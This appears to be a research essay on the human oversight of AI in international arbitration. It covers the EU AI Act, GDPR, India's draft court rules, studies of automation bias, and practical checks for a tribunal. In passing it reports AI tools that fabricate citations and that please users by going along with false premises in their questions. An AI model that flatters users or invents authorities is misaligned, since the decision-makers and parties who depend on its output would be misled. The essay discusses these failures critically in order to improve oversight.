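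The EU AI Act's oversight duties fit arbitrators awkwardly. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank can do this by choosing suitable employees, but a sole arbitrator would have to assign the task to herself. If only the chair of a three-member tribunal uses the tool, it is unclear whether the other two members are also deployers.

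According to *Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration* (2025), published by the European Association of Private International Law, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT may become high-risk when an arbitrator uses it for legal reasoning. The European Commission looks first at how the provider presents the product. If the provider markets it for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. If the provider does exclude them, the arbitrator may take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which applies to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. On a literal reading, an arbitrator who asks a chatbot to apply the law could become responsible for the technical documentation of a product she cannot inspect.

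That would be an absurd result, and the Act's separate definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" could avoid it. That term describes a few questions typed into a chatbot better than a change of purpose does. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on Article 25.

Point 8(a) does not cover parties and their lawyers, since they do not act on behalf of the decision-maker. The Commission also excludes party-appointed experts but may include court-appointed ones, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog would treat tribunal-appointed experts like those appointed by a court.

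The Commission lists arbitral institutions among ADR bodies. Sixteen institutions, including the ICC, the LCIA and the AAA's international division, dispute this in the *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026), which the SCC Arbitration Institute published. They argue that they administer cases without deciding them, and that the Commission already excludes the administration of courts. They want the label to apply to AI used "by, or on behalf of, the arbitral tribunal" in its deciding role. The institutions have an interest in lighter regulation, but their argument is sound for administrative work. It would not exempt an institution's drafting tool once a tribunal used it to write reasons.

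Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed all of these duties until 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties' geographical reach is unsettled. The Act covers deployers outside the EU if the AI's output "is used in the Union", but the Commission has not explained whether that includes an award made in Singapore when the losing party has assets in France.

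### Decisions that lean on a score

Under EU data protection law, it matters how much a decision depends on a machine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. (Heep and colleagues attribute this rule to the AI Act.) The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

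If any human signature made a decision less than "solely" automated, the rule would be easy to avoid. The EU's Court of Justice made avoiding it harder in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had rejected a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to.

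By analogy, if a company's software recommends who should win and the arbitrator nearly always agrees, the recommendation might itself count as the decision. But Article 22 protects only human beings, so the two companies in the pump dispute could not rely on it, while an employee challenging a dismissal might. The court also did not say how much reliance is too much. The referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that an arbitrator is deferring to the tool, though, because a careful reviewer will also agree most of the time with a tool that is right in 95 cases out of 100.

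Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

According to the European Commission, the 2025 amendments to the consumer ADR directive require that the parties be told about automated decision-making and allow them to request a human review of the outcome. The value of that right will depend on whether the reviewer re-examines the case or only reads the result.

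### India's draft court regulations

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), open to public comment until 15 July 2026, define "human-in-the-loop" as mandatory human review, supervision and verification, with the final decision and responsibility always resting with a human. They would also ban using AI to score witnesses' credibility and basing judicial outcomes solely on AI-generated analysis.

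| Condition | EU AI Act | India's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding of the system's limits; competence and training | Regular training, including on hallucinations |
| The record | No express rule | Reasonable care to verify output, with a possible waiver |
| Time | No express rule | No express rule |
| Freedom to reject | Ability to disregard or override the output | Full discretion to accept, modify or reject it |
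| Own view | Awareness of automation bias | "Independent judicial evaluation" |
| Responsibility | Not part of Article 14 | Rests exclusively on the officer, who cannot blame the tool |

Neither text mentions time, although lack of time is probably the most common cause of nominal oversight. The waiver in the Indian draft is also a weakness, because the responsible officer may skip verification by recording reasons in writing, and the draft doesn't limit which reasons are acceptable. The separate ban on adjudication without human review should stop a judge from waiving review of a drafted judgment, but it is less clear whether the ban would stop a judge from relying on an unchecked research memo.

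The regulations probably do not apply to arbitration. They define "Court" to include "Tribunals", which could cover an arbitral tribunal if read in isolation. But their other provisions are written for tribunals that have a chairperson or president, maintain a register of their AI systems and submit an annual transparency report. These are permanent public bodies, such as India's company law tribunals. Three arbitrators appointed for one confidential case could not sensibly do these things.

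Parties to an arbitration could still adopt parts of the text by agreement. *Beyond the Courtroom* (Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2026) advises against adopting it wholesale because a court is a single public institution, while in arbitration the lawyers, the tribunal and the institution use AI for different reasons. It also says the draft barely regulates parties and counsel. This understates the draft's coverage, since regulation 43 requires them to declare AI assistance in any document they file. But the rules on verification, rejection and responsibility would suit an arbitrator well without the draft's committees and registers.

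### Whether the standard is too vague

Singh and Sharma complain that soft law defines only in general terms where assistance ends and adjudication begins. The word "meaningful" is similarly general. An arbitrator who has spent two hours on a draft cannot tell from it whether she should spend four.

The complaint is stronger when we compare her with arbitrators who use no AI. Nobody asks them to show that they read the exhibits, took enough time or reached their own view before borrowing paragraphs from the winner's brief, because courts generally assume that they did. On this view, the standard holds AI users to a stricter and less precise test than the one other arbitrators face.

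A detailed award used to be some evidence that somebody had worked on the case, because writing eighty pages of reasons took weeks. This was true even if a secretary had done much of the work. An AI-drafted award of the same length does not show that anybody studied the file, so it is reasonable to ask for other evidence.

A standard for meaningful oversight can be vague at the margin and still settle clear cases. People can reasonably disagree about whether two hours or four is enough to review a 60-page draft, but an arbitrator who signed it twenty minutes after receiving it cannot have read it. Arbitration already relies on such standards. For example, the Model Law requires a "full opportunity" to present a case, which nobody has reduced to a number of hours.

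The objection that these conditions create a double standard is harder to dismiss. An arbitrator who signs a secretary's draft unread, or pastes in the winner's argument without testing it, fails the same conditions as one who does this with a chatbot's text. To be consistent, the conditions should apply to all borrowed text. Arbitrators would then have one less reason to hide AI use, since they would gain nothing by passing off the software's draft as a secretary's.

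If arbitrators had to prove after the award that they had met all six conditions, losing parties would often dispute their hours and notes, including in many cases where the arbitrators had done their job. The conditions are more useful before the work starts, when a tribunal can still arrange access to the record, a realistic timetable and a fee that does not depend on accepting the draft.

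## How well people catch errors in AI drafts

An arbitrator who has the record, the time and the authority to reject an AI draft can still miss an error that decides the case. No published experiment seems to have measured how often arbitrators do. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* answers the worry about rubber-stamping with "I prefer not to be cynical", and expects human reviewers to be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. They may be at first, but the novelty will wear off.

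Public failures do not show how often reviewers miss errors either. ABA Journal reports on two US federal judges who withdrew error-filled opinions, and the Quebec award is a similar case. But nobody counts the drafts in which a reviewer caught the error, so we cannot tell whether reviewers miss one error in a hundred or one in two. The nearest evidence comes from law students, judges and doctors.

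### Law students and judges

The experiment closest to an arbitrator's review is in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). Courts grant default judgments when a defendant does not respond to a claim. The researchers built an AI assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles. It checks a file against seven legal requirements, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each, and quotes the lines of the file that support the recommendation. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave each student 12 real files and up to ten minutes per file. Some students had the assistant, and others had only the documents.

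Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of the requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the others, and took 26 per cent less time. Their ability to spot defects improved most where the sum a creditor requested did not match its original complaint. Unaided students caught 61 per cent of the 18 such defects, and aided students caught 94 per cent. Aided students also caught most of the assistant's own mistakes, but across the requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

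These results probably overstate how well an arbitrator would catch errors in a draft award. Each question had a yes-or-no answer that a quoted line could often settle, and the assistant was right between 87 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the requirement. Whether a storm excused a late delivery is harder to check. But the students were new to the work, and an experienced arbitrator may notice more.

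The same project also measured how well people review files without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments the Los Angeles court had granted and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Six of the 92 requests they sampled had such defects, and the court had rejected none of the six. The court's attorneys spent about four minutes on each case. Any fair test of AI-assisted review has to compare it with ordinary human review, which also misses errors.

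The largest trial with judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured output rather than how well judges caught errors. It randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received a chatbot called JudgeGPT with training on how to use it, another received the chatbot with only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Districts with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3 per cent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The researchers use appeals as a sign of quality, which is reasonable for courts, although a losing party may not notice an error or may lack the money to appeal. Appeals are rare in arbitration, so they can't serve as a sign of quality there.

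Judges in some American courts have worked for longer with another kind of machine advice, risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes the first randomised trial in a working court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, yet their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who did not see it. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over the years. The review concludes that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

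That conclusion is somewhat reassuring, but a judge given a risk score must still reach and explain the decision, whereas a draft award already contains a decision and the reasons for it. The trial also shows that frequent overrides are not necessarily good ones, since the judges departed from the recommendations in 30 per cent of cases and made about as many errors as before. This fits the policy scholar Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed tool look acceptable.

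### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see who notices them, which is the most direct way to measure automation bias. Arbitration has no comparable experiment.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while the group given recommendations without deliberate errors scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

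That gap is an average over all six cases. If physicians lost nothing in the three cases where the advice had no errors, they lost about 28 points in the other three. The loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger still, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. Unlike the physicians, who could ignore ChatGPT, an arbitrator reviewing an AI draft has to read it.

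Experienced people catch more AI errors than novices, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers got 79.7 per cent of mammograms right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. An arbitrator whose tool performed well in her last ten cases is much like those radiologists after the first ten images.

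Other studies found far less harm. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in only 12 of those did a pathologist adopt an AI error that made the diagnosis worse. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations, but the rate is low partly because the AI was usually right. As a share of the wrong predictions it is about one in ten, still much lower than the rate among the radiologists. The reasons for the difference are unclear, but the pathologists used a real system that was rarely wrong, while the radiologists saw invented suggestions that were wrong nearly a third of the time.

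In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The clearest lesson for lawyers in the medical research comes from the 48 decisions in which a physician had started with the right answer and the AI had given a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

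These numbers are small, and the convincing citations were not assigned at random, so the questions with plausible sources may have been harder. The pattern still suggests that genuine but misdescribed judgments are a particular danger, because an arbitrator who looks up the case will find that it exists and may then check the draft's description of it less carefully.

The counts that Chanda and colleagues report also give a rough overall catch rate for the physicians. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, or about a third. In 44 of the 92, the physician had also been wrong before seeing the AI's answer. None of those 44 ended up right, compared with 31 of the other 48.

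Fluent legal writing can hide serious defects. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers had language models write judgments for the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's appeal body for public procurement. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, yet at first glance the judgments looked valid even to the jury. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

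### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or answer to pull later estimates towards it, even when that first number or answer deserves no weight. Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not depend on trusting a machine, so a figure in a secretary's memo can have the same effect as one in an AI draft.

Judges are susceptible to anchoring. Thomson Reuters cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges by Cornell and Vanderbilt researchers, in which anchoring influenced the judges' decisions. *Man and machine* lists more experiments with the same result, and a 2012 study of real criminal cases in which somebody had miscalculated the range recommended by sentencing guidelines. The miscalculated ranges appear to have pulled the sentences towards them.

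*Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, published by Susan Franck and colleagues in 2017, is the main experimental source on arbitrators. They gave international arbitrators decision problems like those researchers had earlier given to judges. The arbitrators often decided by intuition and performed at least as well as the judges. The study predates AI drafting and did not involve reviewing a text, but it offers no reason to expect arbitrators to resist anchors that influence judges.

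Suppose the buyer in the pump dispute claims 5 million in lost profits and the seller concedes 1 million. These figures are anchors too, but they pull in opposite directions and everyone can see them. If an AI draft proposes 3.6 million, the arbitrator may reject its reasoning, recalculate, and still settle on a figure closer to 3.6 million than she would have reached without the draft. Deleting the draft after she has read it does not help. She can easily protect herself by asking the tool to leave all amounts blank until she has worked out her own.

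### An illustrative calculation

A draft award contains many statements, so even a low error rate per statement can make at least one error likely. Suppose a hypothetical draft has 40 statements, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 55 per cent.

If a reviewer catches half of the errors, each proposition has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong after review. The expected number of errors falls from 0.8 to 0.4 per draft, but about 33 per cent of the awards she signs will still contain at least one error. To bring that share below 5 per cent, she would have to catch nearly 94 per cent of the errors.

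| Illustrative assumption | Chance that at least one error remains |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no review | 55% |
| Reviewer catches a third | 42% |
| Reviewer catches half | 33% |
| Reviewer catches nine in ten | 8% |
| Reviewer tires: her catch rate falls steadily from a half to zero | 45% |
| Errors come in groups of four, no review | 18% |
| Groups of four; she notices half of the errors and corrects only those | 17% |
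| Groups of four, all from one premise that she questions half the time | 10% |
| Groups of four; noticing any one leads her to the other three | 1% |

The rows on groups keep the same average of 0.8 errors per draft but assume that the errors cluster. If the tool misreads a clause on delivery dates, for example, it may get the breach, the delay, the interest period and the costs wrong together. Fewer drafts then contain errors, but those that do have about four each. If the reviewer finds one mistake and corrects only that line, her review achieves almost nothing, because she is unlikely to notice all four. If she instead asks what caused the error and traces its effects through the draft, she removes nearly all the risk.

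Tiredness has a similar effect. The reviewer in the table catches half of the errors at the start and none by the end, which leaves her only 10 points better than no review. A reviewer whose catch rate falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent still averages 50 per cent, but the chance of a surviving error rises from about 5 per cent in the first ten propositions to 14 per cent in the last ten. Awards usually put the procedural history first and the decisive reasoning and the amounts later, so she should review the reasoning first.

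The model is crude because it counts all errors equally, and many are harmless, such as a wrong date for a letter that nobody disputes. If only one error in ten could affect the result, a reviewer who catches half of all errors reduces the chance that the draft contains an important one from 8 per cent to 4 per cent. The model also ignores omissions, such as a missing defence, because it counts only the 40 propositions in the draft.

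The 2 per cent rate is also a guess. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that leading legal research tools hallucinated more than 17 per cent of the time, but that figure is for older tools and for whole answers, which contain several propositions each. If the error rate were 5 per cent per proposition, 87 per cent of unreviewed drafts would contain an error.

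### What helps reviewers

The safeguard lawyers recommend most often is deciding before seeing the AI's answer, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians either to see an AI's opinion first or to write down their own answers before consulting it. The group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and the other group 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

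However, the AI in that trial scored 87 per cent or more on its own, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who relied on it usually did better. The trial therefore gives little evidence about which order protects a reviewer when the AI is wrong. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, yet they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 17 of 48 cases. Deciding first is not a reliable way to catch errors, and an arbitrator's personal mandate is still the stronger reason for her to do it.

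Everett and colleagues also reported that the physicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the AI, and that the transcripts suggested these answers influenced the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent. An arbitrator who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it without revealing her provisional view.

A prompt to slow down at the right moment seems to help. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly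 be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the physicians saw both warnings together, we cannot tell which one worked.

A tribunal could copy this by running a second tool over the draft, but if most of the tool's warnings are false, an arbitrator may start dismissing them without checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55 per cent, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong.

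An AI's explanations help people catch its errors less than one might expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to an AI answer when it is harder to check. To make checking easier, Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant to quote the case file and let the user open the page. The same approach would suit a draft award, with each finding linked to the paragraph of the witness statement that it relies on. The arbitrator could then open the passage in seconds, but she would still have to read it and judge whether it supports the finding.

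In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, they gave up a correct judgment because of wrong advice. This rate was similar with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. If the same holds for damages, a hurried arbitrator may not accept bad figures more often, but her errors may be larger when she does.

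Training has mixed results. The physicians whose scores fell 14 points because of planted errors had all completed 20 hours of training. In Pakistan's courts, training on JudgeGPT helped by moving judges towards tasks such as improving their own text and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. Teaching people which tasks to give the tool may work better than telling them to be critical of its answers. Bad experiences may also teach caution. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never seen one. However, students who check more also find more invented citations, so the checking may be the cause rather than the result.

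The evidence on accountability is the thinnest. None of these trials compared reviewers who were held answerable for their mistakes with reviewers who were not. Courts punish some lawyers who cite invented cases, but Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year. Far more people now use AI to draft, so sanctions may have lowered the rate of fabrication even as the total rose. Still, signing a document does not guarantee that the signer has checked it.

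### Whether the AI would do better alone

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination did worse on tasks that involved making a decision but better on tasks that involved creating something. People added most when they were better at the task than the AI.

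Later results are less discouraging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI scored slightly below the AI alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Law students using the default-judgment assistant scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the margins were too small to be conclusive. Both results are consistent with people correcting some of the AI's errors and adding a few of their own.

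Models may also apply law more consistently than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that three families of models varied less than 123 retired judges in the sentences they gave for two fictional crimes.

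These findings support using AI to remind an arbitrator of a rule she has overlooked, or to ask whether she is deciding out of sympathy, but they do not show that the models decide better than judges. A judge who bends precedent for a sympathetic defendant may be biased or may be using the discretion the law gives her, and the experiment cannot show which. Both studies also used short invented cases. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a settled set of facts, whereas many arbitrations depend on which witness the arbitrator believes.

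Consistency also depends on which model is deciding. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* argues that the choice between models could matter as much as the choice between arbitrators does now, because different decision-makers reach different results on the same law and facts. A single model used across thousands of cases would treat similar parties alike, but if it habitually misread a common clause, it would repeat the same mistake in every case, whereas human arbitrators who misread the clause would not all misread it in the same way.

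## Agreements, checks and records in an ordinary arbitration

Reviewers often miss errors in a finished draft, so a tribunal needs to prevent some of them earlier, through what it agrees with the parties and how it works with the file. Suppose the pump dispute goes to three arbitrators under the ICC's 2026 rules. The buyer claims 5 million dollars in lost profits. The seller blames a storm that closed the port and says the buyer lost 1 million at most. The file holds six witness statements, two expert reports and 2,000 pages of exhibits, and the chair wants an AI tool to help her with it. All times given for this case are rough estimates.

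### An agreement before the dispute

The best time for companies to agree on the use of AI in arbitration is when they sign their contract, because neither knows yet which of them would gain from a delay. CIArb offers a template that parties can sign on its own or include in their arbitration clause. The template's operative provisions start at clause 4.

| Clause | What the parties agree | What they should settle before signing |
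|---|---|---|
| 4 | Parties, their representatives and their experts may use AI | Nothing further |
| 5 | They will use only permitted tools, which they list or describe | Whether a list of products will still make sense in five years |
| 6 | They will use the tools only for permitted tasks, such as research, document review and language improvement | Whether to add translation, summaries and drafting, which are missing from the options |
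| 7 | Users will disclose the tool, version and intended use, verify the output, correct errors even after filing, and protect confidential data | How to bind lawyers and experts, who do not sign |
| 8 | The tribunal may investigate any AI use, appoint an AI expert and ask for prompts | Whether privilege protects the prompts |
| 9 | Private use that does not interfere with the case remains free | What "private" means |
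| 10 | Arbitrators may use the tools they consider appropriate, but must disclose them first, analyse the case themselves and verify the output | Whether a party can block a tool |
| 11 | CIArb's guideline guides everyone and prevails over the agreement | Which text governs objections |

The template needs editing before anyone signs it. Clause 9 refers to "this procedural order", although it is part of an agreement. More importantly, the template is unclear about what happens when a party objects to an arbitrator's tool. Clause 10 leaves the choice to the arbitrators, but under the guideline they should not use the tool if the parties disagree, and clause 11 gives the guideline precedence. However, that part of the guideline applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", and clause 10 may be such an agreement. Adding one sentence to state which rule applies would resolve this.

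Writing a good-practice duty into the contract can also expose the award to challenge. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* notes that a court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement. Clause 10 bars arbitrators from relying on any AI output they have not independently verified. If the chair overlooks one wrong date in a chronology, the losing party can argue that she broke the agreed procedure. A court may well ignore such a small breach, but parties should include only duties they expect a careful arbitrator to meet every time.

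Two lawyers could adapt the template in a couple of hours. It prevents later arguments about whether anyone may use AI at all, but it becomes a formality if the lawyers leave the brackets unfilled or if the listed tools are no longer available when a dispute arises. No study seems to have tested whether such agreements prevent disputes.

### The first procedural meeting

The pump contract doesn't mention AI, so the subject first comes up at the case management conference, which an ICC tribunal must hold within 30 days of receiving the file. ICC tribunals also used to draw up terms of reference, a signed record of the claims, the issues and the applicable rules, agreed between the parties and arbitrators. Salomon (2026), the president of the ICC's court of arbitration, explains in *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* that terms of reference are now optional.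 Salomon adds that they were already optional in the expedited procedure, where tribunals drew them up in fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 cases. Most tribunals will probably deal with AI in their first procedural order instead.

Terms of reference are in essence a contract, and according to a Mondaq client alert on AI clauses, they can sometimes override the original arbitration agreement. Changing them normally requires everyone's consent, whereas a tribunal can amend its own procedural order when a tool changes. If the parties do want terms of reference, these should contain only what will not change, such as the arbitrators' promise to decide personally. The rest should go in the procedural order.

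The alert recommends covering permitted uses, disclosure, human oversight, confidentiality, objections and costs. On costs, a tribunal could follow the ICC's approach to secretaries, whose fees may not add to the parties' bill. The alert also argues that early notice could protect an award, because courts have tended to defer to arbitrators who used a secretary after giving the parties a chance to comment. But Wolters Kluwer's essay on the ICC rules argues that party consent cannot cure the delegation of the decision itself.

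CIArb's template order comes in two forms. The short form has one operative sentence, which adopts CIArb's guideline as guidance for the tribunal and everyone else involved. It is quick to adopt but leaves almost every practical question open.

The long form's disclosure duties apply to "High Risk AI Use", CIArb's own term, which is unrelated to the high-risk category in the EU AI Act. Anyone who uses AI in this way must promptly disclose the tool, the document or activity involved, and any passages that generative AI drafted. They must also certify that they have not exposed confidential information to an unauthorised party. If the use relates to a submission or a party's expert report, the other side has seven days to comment, and a reply may follow within another seven. It will be hard to identify AI-drafted passages in a brief that several lawyers have revised many times.

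For the tribunal's own high-risk uses, the procedure is slower. Suppose the seller objects to the chair's plan to have AI summarise the evidence:

1. On day 0, the chair gives written notice of the tool and the use.
2. By day 14, the parties may file briefs, and either may ask for a hearing by telephone or video.
3. On about day 21, the tribunal hears them.
4. By day 35, it may issue a written decision to go ahead, with measures to reduce the risks. If it misses this deadline, it must not use the tool.

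The template counts the last deadline from the hearing, so that deadline has no start date if nobody asks for a hearing. The order also conflicts with the guideline it adopts, because it lets the tribunal proceed over an objection, while under the guideline the tribunal should refrain. A tribunal that uses the template should fix both points, preferably by letting itself decide after hearing the objection. In the pump dispute, the seller might object mainly because some exhibits show the prices it charges other customers. The tribunal can then keep those exhibits out of the tool and use it for the rest.

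The chair can avoid most of the delay by giving notice of every intended use at once. At the meeting, the tribunal fills in the template's two blank lists. It lists spell-checking, date calculations and searches of the file as safe, and summaries of evidence, chronologies, lists of issues and second opinions as high-risk. It also records that no arbitrator will use AI to assess witnesses, set amounts or draft reasons. This takes perhaps an extra hour and lets the parties object while the tribunal can still change its plans.

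Reed Smith's *AI in IA* asks whether clauses like these solve a problem that is more imagined than real, and cause more trouble than the problem itself. That doubt is fair for a tribunal that will use only a legal database and a spell-checker, and one paragraph in the order is enough in that case. According to the Mondaq alert, it was unlikely that most parties or arbitrators were using AI clauses yet, so there is little experience to show whether the long form is worth its delays.

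### Choosing a secure tool

The ICC's 2026 rules now place a duty of confidentiality directly on arbitrators. According to Salomon, the exceptions are for public information, the parties' agreement, legal requirements, and what an arbitrator needs to disclose to protect a legal right or meet disclosure obligations. It is unclear whether sending the file to a software supplier would breach this duty, but the parties' agreement to a named tool removes the doubt. Before proposing a tool, the chair should find out:

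- whether the supplier keeps what she enters, and for how long;
- whether it trains its models on that material;
- which other companies process the data;
- whether she can delete everything at the end;
- whether the supplier will warn her before it changes the model.

Parties can easily forget to ask which other companies are involved in an AI tool. CIArb warns that one application may combine several tools and platforms, which can make it difficult to tell where the data is. According to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026), the Vienna centre recommends that parties investigate AI tools in advance and disclaims liability for their use. A party harmed by a leak therefore could not expect to recover from the centre.

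Reading the supplier's terms takes about an hour, and the check becomes a formality if the chair relies instead on the word "secure" in an advertisement. Even good terms are only promises, and an independent security audit is better evidence that the supplier keeps them. Removing names from the documents gives limited protection, because anyone in the pump trade could recognise the dispute from the port, date and model of pump.

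### Working with the file

The chair reads the six witness statements before she opens the tool. They run to 90 pages, or about 36,000 words, and take nearly two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. She then writes half a page on each issue, with her provisional answer, the evidence for it and what would change her mind. She calculates the damages herself, so that a figure from the tool cannot anchor hers.

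She gives the tool only documents from the file and turns off its web search. Many legal systems let arbitrators research the law themselves, but Aceris Law cautions that this does not necessarily let them decide a case on a new legal theory without hearing the parties. Limiting the tool to the file makes it less likely to introduce such a theory or an outside fact, though it still could, because the model also draws on what it learned in training.

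The wording of her questions matters too. Practitioners quoted by Troutman (2025) complain that AI tries to please the user and rarely points out false premises in a question. If she asks why the seller accepted the risk of storms, the tool will probably supply reasons, even if the contract put that risk on the buyer. She should instead ask it to list every passage about the weather at the port that month, with page numbers. Mondaq similarly regards a request for authorities as close to research, but says that asking which party has the stronger argument leaves the adjudicating to the system.

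Next she traces each statement in the output to its source. Troutman also reports the complaint that AI "can't tell the difference between a submission and an arbitrator's reasoning". In the pump file, the tool might write that the storm closed the port for four days. That figure could come from the harbour master's log, a witness or the seller's brief. A brief is only argument, so she should note the type of source for each statement as well as the page.

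She opens every cited authority, reads the passage in context, and checks that the court held what the draft attributes to it. She needs to do this even when the AI tool is connected to a legal database. BCLP's *AI in International Arbitration* cites an older finding that Westlaw's AI research product hallucinated more than 34 per cent of the time, though newer versions may do better.

Finally, she sends the summary, but not her provisional notes, to both parties and gives them a week to correct it. If the storm is missing, the seller's lawyer will notice. The AAA has built this step into its AI arbitrator. Her covering letter should explain that the witness statements prevail over the summary and that a party who does not reply will not be treated as having accepted it.

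| Check | Failure it prevents | Time | How it becomes a formality | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record first | Missing what the tool leaves out | 2.5 hours for the statements | She skims because a summary will follow | No direct test |
| Note a provisional view | Adopting the tool's answer | 1.5 hours | The note is vague enough to fit any result | Weak and mixed, from trials with doctors |
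| Limit the tool to the file | Facts or theories the parties never saw | 15 minutes | Web search stays on | None in arbitration |
| Trace statements to sources | Treating argument as evidence | 2 hours for 40 statements | She confirms the quotation but reads nothing around it | Indirect, from law students using a tool that quoted the file |
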